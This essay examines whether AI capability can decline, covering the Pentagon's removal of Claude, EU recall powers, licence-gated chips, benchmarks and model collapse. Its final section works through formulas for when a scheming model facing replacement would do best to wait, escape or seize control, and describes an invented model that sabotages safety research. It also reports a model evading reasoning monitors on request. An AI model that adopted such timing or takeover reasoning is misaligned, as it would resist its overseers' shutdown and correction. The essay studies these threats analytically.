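The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Claude by up to about a month. On 10 September, Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by 5 October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean article on the BBC's findings, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

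The removal took about seven months from the president's order. The government evidently expected it to be slow. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months even while calling the model a security risk, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over much of the work. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, so his account is weak evidence about the models. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on any single model and that the Pentagon would now use several. Using several would make it easier to drop any one of them.

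Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. The official blamed the government's AI platform, which didn't allow staff to build agents or connect a model to their email. Much of that gap therefore comes from permissions and the harness, so switching models would not close it.

#### What the courts decided

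Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March. She gave her final judgment on 27 August. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, and on 25 September it upheld the decision by two votes to one.

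| Measure against Anthropic | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using its products | San Francisco | Blocked |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with it | San Francisco | Blocked |
| Risk label under an older defence procurement law | San Francisco | Struck down |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems under a 2018 supply chain law | Washington | Upheld |

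Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

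The two courts disagreed about how much control a developer keeps over a model once a customer has it. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered part of the contract. It also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the other court, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model already running on a national security system. She also noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

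If Anthropic has no access to a customer's installed copy of its model, it can't switch that copy off, but it could still train new limits into the next version. A customer that wants the newest model has to trust the developer again with every release.

Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. An ordinary customer can stop using a model without a special law, and much of the legal fight was about whether the government could make others stop too.

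### Laws that can take a model off the market

The US laws in the Anthropic case concern what the government and its contractors buy, and private customers could keep using Claude throughout. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system from reaching more customers, and recall as taking it back from existing users or disabling it.

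The European Commission can demand documents and test a model before it issues a formal order under the EU AI Act. It may also begin a dialogue with the developer, who can avoid the order by making binding commitments. The order is termed a "request" in the Act, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

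The Commission gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There has therefore been little time for a case to lead to a forced withdrawal.

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities have separate powers over finished AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. If a system breaks the rules and endangers people's health, safety or rights, an authority can order its supplier to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a European dispute like the Pentagon's.

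Regulators have more experience stopping AI services under privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure what happens when a widely used model suddenly becomes unavailable. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose over the same period, so many of the programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT rather than learned to work without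 it.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder step against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025. The app was unavailable in the country's app stores for about two months, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. Blocking new downloads limits a system's growth but leaves its current use mostly intact. A recall order also leaves some use in place when the weights are open, because it can't reach copies on private hardware ("What outlasts a model's retirement?").

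### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but these controls don't stop chips that have already arrived from working. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop or slow down unless a regulator regularly renews their licence.

James Petrie set out one such design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The process has four steps:

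1. The regulator approves the chip's owner and creates a licence, a small file that names the chip and the amount of use it allows. It signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The firmware uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. It also checks that the licence belongs to this chip and is not an old one that someone is trying to use again.
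4. The chip keeps track of its use and stops doing AI work when the allowance runs out, until the owner loads a new licence.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a regulator could shut down a group of chips. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days of normal use and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the regulator stops renewing them, the share of chips still working after t days is

share working = 1 − t/90

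so a third of the chips stop within 30 days and all of them within 90. Shorter licences would work faster, but an owner would also have less time to deal with a lost file or a mistaken refusal.

#### What exists so far

Much of the technology is already in use for other purposes. Petrie's design needs a chip that accepts only approved firmware, can't return to an older version of it, and has protected memory for its records. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when he wrote, had all of these. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers can unlock later by buying a digital certificate. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software to help data centres monitor their chips, including their locations.

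None of these products lets a regulator turn off an AI chip by declining to renew a licence. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

Someone with the right equipment could also attack a firmware licence physically, by tampering with the chip's memory or resetting its record of use. Petrie thought such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he proposed a stronger version, with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip that each check the licence independently. An attacker would have to defeat many of them to restore normal performance. The circuits would have to be designed into new chips, so they could not control the chips that people already own.

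#### Objections

Reber's main objection is that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in off switch. Expiring licences partly avoid this problem because nobody can send the chip a command to turn off. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could make licences to keep banned chips running, but could not use the key to stop anyone else's chips. But an attacker who kept the licensing office offline for long enough could shut down every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and power companies. Longer licences or several independent offices would reduce that danger, but would make shutdown slower or less certain.

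Foreign buyers may not want chips that another country can disable. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. If buyers turned to Chinese chips, the United States would lose sales and the control it had hoped to gain. But a government might allow exports of licensed chips that it would otherwise ban, and some buyers would prefer a chip with conditions to none.

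A government could also abuse this power. Lin found that the US government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a government that controlled chip licences could have threatened the company's whole business instead of its government contracts. Courts would be a slow defence, since Lin's final judgment came six months after the first order, twice the length of the 90-day licence in the example.

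Another drawback of a simple licence is that it identifies a chip and not the model running on it, so refusing to renew the licences for a cloud company's chips would stop its harmless customers along with the dangerous one. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the value of being able to stop a dangerous system ("Can loss of capability or influence be used as a safety measure?").

### How long chips last without replacements

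Without expiring licences, a country or company that can't buy new chips loses its existing ones only as they break. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a rough idea of the rate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' attached memory. Scaled up to a year, that is

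(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9%

If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, the share left after t years would be 0.91ᵗ. About 75% would remain after three years, and half after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years

This almost certainly exaggerates the permanent loss, because the 220 events are interruptions to a training run, not dead chips. Restarting a machine can clear some faults, and the chips can route around damaged areas of memory. One bad chip can also cause several interruptions. If a third of the faults were permanent, the loss would be 3% a year and half the chips would still work after about 23 years. Technicians can also repair machines or combine working parts from broken ones.

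But an owner could lose the use of chips faster than Meta's count suggests. The count includes only faults that interrupted the training run, and 54 days of data on fairly new chips can't show how they behave when they are old. Chips also depend on power supplies, cooling and network equipment, and an owner who couldn't replace those might lose the use of many working chips at once.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a newer study covering a longer period, examined two and a half years of records from 1,056 Nvidia chips in a university supercomputer. The H100s had memory errors more often than the older A100s, but their other critical parts were more reliable. The researchers estimated that a large system would need about 5% more capacity than it uses to cover failures. That 5% includes chips that are only temporarily out of service, so it isn't an annual rate of loss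 and can't simply replace the 9%.

Most owners who can still buy chips replace them long before half have failed. Amazon, for example, shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of change in AI. An owner cut off from new supplies would keep its old machines running longer and would fall behind mainly because competitors had more and better chips.

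## Is it safe to assume that AI capability only grows?

The answer depends on what is assumed to grow. Individual model versions clearly lose capability or influence through drift, retirement and competition, though some also gain abilities after release. The best available model has improved with few interruptions, but it got worse for about three weeks in June 2026. AI's total influence has grown so far, and people disagree about whether anything could reverse that.

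### Why the record cannot fall

Charts of AI progress usually show the best score so far. If cᵢ is the score of model i, then

record(t) = the largest cᵢ among models released by time t

A new release either beats the record or leaves it where it was, so the line can never go down. It would stay at its peak even if every developer closed and deleted its models. What people can use follows a different rule:

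available frontier(t) = the largest cᵢ among models in service at time t

When the best model leaves service, this number drops to the score of the next best.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason before answering. That trend, fitted to data up to 1 September 2026, put the highest score at about 165.5 in early September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

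The leading models' scores have been close since then. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. Differences of a point or two mean little because Epoch AI's estimate for the same model can change by that much. Fable 5.1, for example, had 164 points in Lee's comparison and 166 in October.

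The pace also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results. The fourth measure gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which indicates steady growth without acceleration. This suggests that harder-to-check skills may be improving more slowly than the headline index.

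The record can also go unbroken for a long time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 led from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's lead as a record run.

### What could lower the best available model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and soon suspended it, along with the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on its index but listed it as unavailable, so the best model people could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, three weeks after the suspension.

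The fall was small because close substitutes existed. It was even smaller on Epoch AI's index, where Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, a gap well within the margin of error. Withdrawing one model can lower the frontier only to the level of the next-best model. Removing every model from the preceding year would have lowered it by about 15 points, to the mid-June 2025 record of 147.5, assuming the older models were still in service.

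If developers stop releasing new models, the capability available to users stops rising, but it falls only if they also keep retiring old models on the usual schedule. While developers withhold new models, the best model in existence may be well ahead of the best one on sale. The website Globaia summarizes a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's published estimate, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

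Third, developers could lose the ability to make such models, as has happened with other technologies. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the experts had left. Relearning how to make it took years and delayed the refurbishment of the warheads.

AI is less exposed to this kind of loss because a trained model is a file that people can run without knowing how to train one, just as they can play a recording without knowing how to compose. If every training team broke up, the best models would keep their scores on fixed tests for as long as the weights and chips lasted, though they would slowly fall behind on new work. If a war or trade embargo cut off the supply of chips, it would first limit how many copies could run. Only much later, as machines failed,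 would it affect whether the largest models could run at all.

### Old weights can gain new abilities

A single version can also improve after release, because a better harness gets more out of the same weights.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested one model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

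| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At maximum effort, the second harness was also cheaper, at about $17,300 for the test compared with $26,100. ARC Prize saw the same pattern in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. These comparisons show how much of a model's capability a harness can leave unused, which someone can later recover by changing the harness without changing the weights. They don't measure improvement over time, because both harnesses existed when the tests took place.

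The harness also matters when comparing models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says OpenAI used its own harness for Astra but doesn't mention one for Sol. Astra's standard score of 62.7% suggests that the new weights account for much, but not all, of the increase.

There are clear cases of AI models gaining capability after release. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an existing OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The following year, Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that getting the same improvement from a larger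 training run would have taken more than five times the compute for most of the techniques, and more than twenty times for some. Several techniques involved a little further training, usually at less than 1% of the original cost, so not all of the gains came from models with unchanged weights. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, which probably leaves less to gain from prompting.

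Safety can improve in the same way. On OpenAI's internal test of how often a model causes harm while using a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 22.0% of cases by itself and in 4.3% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Dangerous abilities can also grow after release, so a test at release gives only a lower bound on what the same weights might do later.

### When a new release is worse

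A developer's next model is usually better overall and still worse at something. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in September and found a gain of 6 points on its overall index. Astra also gave false answers much less often when it didn't know something. But it scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the standard formula

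chance that Astra's work wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)) ≈ 44%

so the older model would win slightly more often. Astra took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, which suggests that it sometimes stopped too soon. Sol also still led all models on the quality of its presentation in a test of long office projects.

Some regressions show up in one organization's tests but not in another's. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's score fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. OpenAI reported a rise from 72.7% to 74.1% on version 1.1 of the same benchmark, using the best score at any level of effort.

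Epoch AI's table contains other apparent steps backwards. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, compared with 126.2 for the March version, and GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both pairs, so the scores don't establish whether the later model was better or worse. A user who assumed it was better could have got worse results on a particular task.

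An index can fall while models improve. The leading score on Artificial Analysis' index fell from 60 in June to 53 in September, after the company changed the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on an earlier version of the index, according to OpenAI's table, and 53 on the later one. The choice of tests also affected the ranking. Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on the earlier version and level with it on the later one.

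More capable models can also be harder to oversee. When OpenAI explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

### Could a lineage poison itself?

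An update can make a model lose skills that earlier versions had. Model collapse is a slower danger that arises when each generation of models is trained on text produced by the previous one.

When models train on text from earlier models, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose a model trains on 100 documents generated by its predecessor, and 1% of the predecessor's output mentions a rare disease. The chance that none of the 100 documents mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model won't learn about the disease, and neither will any model trained only on its output. Every other rare subject can be lost the same way in each generation, so the text becomes steadily more uniform.

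Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in their 2024 paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well, and their output became repetitive. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

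That result pointed to the main reply. In practice, people add AI-written text to the existing stock of human text and don't throw the old text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Let E be the error of the first generation. If every generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after n generations is

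E × n

If every generation trains on all the data so far, real and generated, the error is at most

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 E. After ten generations the error is ten times as large in the first case and at most 1.55 times as large in the second. Their experiments with text, images and molecules followed the same pattern.

This reply is incomplete, because a bounded error can still limit progress. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a similar simple model that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop larger training sets from helping. If that holds, a lineage of models would stop improving but wouldn't get worse. Other papers studied the effect of selecting which generated data to train on. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues found that discarding bad generated examples prevented collapse even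 when the checker made mistakes, because the checker adds information that the model's output lacks. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this kind of selection, since a program can confirm that an answer is right before a model learns from it.

The record score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130 in June 2024 to more than 160 two years later, while AI-written text spread across the web. This is good evidence against a general decline. It is weaker evidence about rare knowledge and variety of style, which popular benchmarks test little and where the collapse theory predicts the earliest losses.

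### AI as a whole can gain while every model is replaced

When a single model declines, people seldom take back its work. In a study of code changes, Kim found that programmers whose model is retired mostly move to the same company's next one. Kim looked only for such moves, so the study would have missed people who stopped using AI, but the enormous growth in use suggests that there are few of them.

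Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this process could end with people losing control of their own institutions, without any sudden leap in capability or any plot by an AI. In their account, the economy serves people because companies need them as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and wages have accounted for about 60% of output for over a century. People can therefore influence companies by what they buy, where they work and when they strike.

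If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, people lose some of the influence that work gives them. Companies that insist on human oversight become slower than their rivals, and investors prefer businesses that can add workers by copying AI systems. People have less reason to learn skills that a machine may soon have, which makes the change harder to reverse. Wages fall as a share of income, and household spending falls with them unless governments redistribute more than they ever have. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread, because companies made rich by AI can use their money to influence politics and culture.

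They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while having less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Good economic figures could hide relative disempowerment for a long time.

The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all work, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index. This is better evidence about how soon the process could happen than about whether it could. A temporary setback for AI wouldn't refute the argument either, because the important question is whether people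 could take the work back, and that gets harder the longer they go without practising it.

Traits, like jobs, can persist when one AI model replaces another. The research group EleutherAI has modelled what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Some of that work is cooperative, which helps people oversee the next generation, and some is uncooperative, which makes oversight harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident. Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, although no individual model lasts. Halving the accident rate brings it just below 10%, the threshold EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily sets for high risk. EleutherAI calculated these figures by assuming that all misbehaviour is passed on to successors, which it says isn't true today,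 so they are better for comparing remedies than for forecasting.

#### Aims that never wear out

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a stronger claim in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), about AI that can do everything people can. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. A digital system could store an exact description of its aims, keep copies in many places and use them to repair any errors. Suppose there are three copies and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote gets that bit wrong with probability

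3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

and more copies make the risk smaller still. They conclude that an institution run by such systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer, if it were powerful enough to defend itself.

Exact storage is the easiest part of this argument to accept. The system would also have to apply old aims to situations nobody had foreseen, and two faithful copies might reach different conclusions. Current AI is far from this kind of permanence, because developers change the weights with every release and retire most versions within two years. The argument does show that developers choose this turnover and that the technology doesn't require it.

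#### Technologies that shrank

History offers several technologies whose influence fell a long way.

| Technology | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landings | Six, from 1969 to 1972 | None since |
| Supersonic airliners | Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 | No successor in service |
| Nuclear warheads | About 70,000 in 1986 | About 12,000 |
| CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans | Worldwide use in the 1980s | Almost none, after a 1987 treaty |
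| Nuclear power | About 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s | About 9%, with similar total output |

These cases show that useful technologies can decline in use. But most had features that AI lacks. A few governments decided whether to fly to the Moon or build warheads. Airlines gave up Concorde because slower aircraft were far cheaper to run, and manufacturers could replace CFCs with other gases. AI has a vast number of users with many purposes, and for much of its work the only alternative is slower, more expensive human labor.

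Frontier AI resembles the Moon programme in one respect. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so a small number of decisions could stop the frontier from advancing. Those decisions would do less to reduce AI's total influence, because much of it comes from models that already exist. A decline in AI may be more likely to resemble that of nuclear power, with AI's share of new activity shrinking while existing systems keep running.

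### When the assumption is cautious and when it isn't

Whether it is wise to assume that AI capability will grow depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose taking a precaution means a loss of 1 unit, and going without it means a loss of 50 units if the bad event happens. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the event is above 1/50, or 2%.

Assuming that AI capability will grow is the careful choice for someone preparing for misuse, because the danger is an increase in capability. This assumption will sometimes lead to spending on threats that never arrive, but capability can rise quickly. OpenAI tested its models, without their usual safeguards, on software flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working attacks in 5.5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 39%. If a bank had planned its defences around the weaker model in July, its plan would have been out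 of date by September. It is also careful to assume growth for a model already in use, because a new harness could reveal abilities that its release tests missed.

People who depend on AI are at risk if it loses capability. A company that checks its software with a fixed model runs the same risk as one with an old spam filter, because attackers change their methods while the model's test scores stay the same. An upgrade could also make monitoring less effective for a team that reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

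The same caution applies to access. A hospital that built a service around Fable 5 in the week of its release would have lost the model within days, and continued improvement in the best models would not have helped its patients. Keeping a tested substitute from another developer costs money every month, but by the same calculation it is worth having even if a long interruption is unlikely.

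## How does the prospect of replacement change an AI's incentives?

Suppose a deployed model can plan and has aims its developer didn't intend. If it expects a newer model with different aims to replace it, it gains less from waiting for a better opportunity, because it may no longer be running when one comes. It might take a risk early, give up on its aims and do its work, or accept a bargain with people. The best choice depends on how fast its prospects are changing, how soon it expects to be replaced, and whether its successors would pursue the same aims.

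Researchers call such a model misaligned, and a schemer if it hides its aims to gain power later. Words like "aims" here describe patterns of behaviour and imply nothing about feelings.

### When waiting pays

Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt today would succeed, such as an attempt to escape the developer's control. Suppose this chance grows at a rate g a year and the model faces a constant risk of replacement, h a year. The chance that it is still in service after t years is e^(−ht), so a plan to act at that point succeeds with probability

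p₀e^(gt) × e^(−ht) = p₀e^((g − h)t)

This rises with t only if g is greater than h.

If models last 14 months on average, close to the service lives of recent ones, h is 12/14, or about 0.86. If the chance of success doubles every six months, g is 0.69/0.5, or about 1.39. Because g is greater than h, the AI does better by waiting. The table compares this case with one where the chance halves every year. Both cases start with an invented 1% chance of success.

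| When the model plans to act | Chance it is still in service | Plan succeeds, if its chance doubles every six months | Plan succeeds, if its chance halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| In six months | 65% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| In a year | 42% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| In two years | 18% | 2.9% | 0.05% |

The last column probably describes a single version better. Its weights don't improve, its users move to newer models, and defenders can use those newer models against it. AI capability grows rapidly at the frontier, but an old version benefits from that growth only if the newer models share its aims. A better harness or wider permissions could still raise an old version's chances for a while.

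A chance can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep doubling. Even a model with good prospects should therefore stop waiting once the growth rate of its chance has slowed to h.

### How an announced date changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes that replacement comes without warning, but developers usually announce a retirement date in advance. Suppose a version's chance of success grows slowly, at g = 0.3. If it could disappear at any moment, it would do best to act at once, because 0.3 is less than 0.86. If notice always comes first, it can safely hold back until the notice arrives and then act just before the date. Ignoring the small growth during the notice period, its average chance of success is then

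p₀ × h / (h − g) = p₀ × 0.86 / 0.56 ≈ 1.5 p₀

or about half as much again as if it had acted at once.

If a version is guaranteed notice of its replacement, any growth in its chances of success is a reason to wait. The date also forces a decision from a fast-improving version that would otherwise have kept waiting. Only a version whose chances are falling is unaffected, since it never had a reason to wait. Announced dates would therefore tend to concentrate attempts in the last days of service. Sudden withdrawals, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, preserve some of the pressure to act early.

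This reasoning describes an ideal planner that keeps track of time, but many deployed models start each conversation with no memory of the others. Such a model can "wait" only in the sense that many separate copies hold back until they see evidence of a retirement date.

### Whether to act at all

The timing rule says when an attempt has the best chance, but not whether it is worth making. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares an AI that stays under human control with one that seizes control. The AI earns one unit of reward at each time step while it runs. Humans shut it down with probability p at each step, and it values each step at γ times the one before. Seizing control costs C and ends the risk of shutdown. The two options are worth

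staying: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control: γ / (1 − γ) − C

Suppose an AI has a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a p = 1% chance of being replaced in each period. Staying in its role is worth about 50 units, and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by seizing it. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if C is below about 49. For a less patient AI that is also more likely to be replaced, with γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, C would have to be below about 3.7.

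These results depend heavily on the assumption that every attempt succeeds. If an attempt instead succeeds with probability q and failure means shutdown, then in the first example even an attempt with no other downside is worthwhile only if 99q is greater than 50, which requires a chance of about 51%. An AI with a 1% chance of success would do much better to comply.

The model also assumes that the AI gets as much of what it wants under human control as it would if it were free. If it gets only a tenth as much, the required chance falls to about 5%. Giving up therefore makes most sense for an AI whose prospects are poor and whose ordinary work partly serves its aims.

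Saklakov's model holds the risk of shutdown and the losses from fighting constant and leaves out successors, so the AI either fights immediately or never does. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that growing capability would complicate this. The humans in the model can only trust the AI or shut it down first, and Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless the AI would be worse off fighting. By the same formulas, though, it would be worse off fighting if the risk of shutdown fell below about 0.01% a step, or if people rewarded it enough for cooperating. Lowering the risk that far would mean almost giving up the ability to shut the AI down, and the model doesn't include bargains in which people reward cooperation.

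### Would successors share the same aims?

Replacement costs a model less if its successor would pursue similar ends. Let s be how much the old model values having a successor carry out its plan, as a fraction of carrying it out itself. Waiting then starts to pay when

g > h(1 − s)

If s is 0.5, the required growth rate falls from 0.86 to 0.43. If s is 1, replacement makes no difference, and any growth is enough.

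The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses an example with three models, whose names were hypothetical when he wrote. GPT-6 can't escape its developer's control, but GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6 has a reason to behave well now and help GPT-8 later only if it expects GPT-8 to serve its aims. That could happen in three ways:

- **Influence over training:** GPT-6 might help to train GPT-7 and pass on its aims. It would need to know how to do this and escape notice, and GPT-7 would then have to do the same for GPT-8.
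- **Trade:** GPT-6 might help GPT-8 escape in the hope of a reward. But GPT-8 doesn't exist yet, so it can't promise anything, and once free it could refuse to pay. Some theorists expect very capable AIs to cooperate anyway by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith thinks they assume this too readily.
- **Similar aims by default:** The models have similar designs and training data, so they may end up with similar aims without any effort by GPT-6.

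The third possibility is the strongest objection to the idea that replacement gives an AI less reason to wait. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's aims to be much closer to GPT-8's than to any given human's. The old model might then side with its successor even if they disagreed about a lot. But he also thinks different training could make AI systems' aims diverge more than people's usually do.

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) are more doubtful that successors will share a model's aims. Many different aims could produce good performance in training, so two misaligned models may have different ones. A model that cares about its own survival gains nothing from a similar successor. Developers could also change the training data between versions to make shared aims less likely.

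Building the successor on a new base model might also help, since hidden traits seldom passed between models with different starting weights in the distillation experiments described earlier. But this evidence is only suggestive, because a preference for owls, like the one in those experiments, is much simpler than a long-term aim.

### Bargaining with a model that expects to be replaced

A model that can't take over alone and can't count on its successors might accept an offer from people. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model in March 2028. It knows it can't take over, so it mostly does as asked while quietly sabotaging safety research. Nobody discovers its aims, and its more capable successor, deployed that December, eventually takes over.

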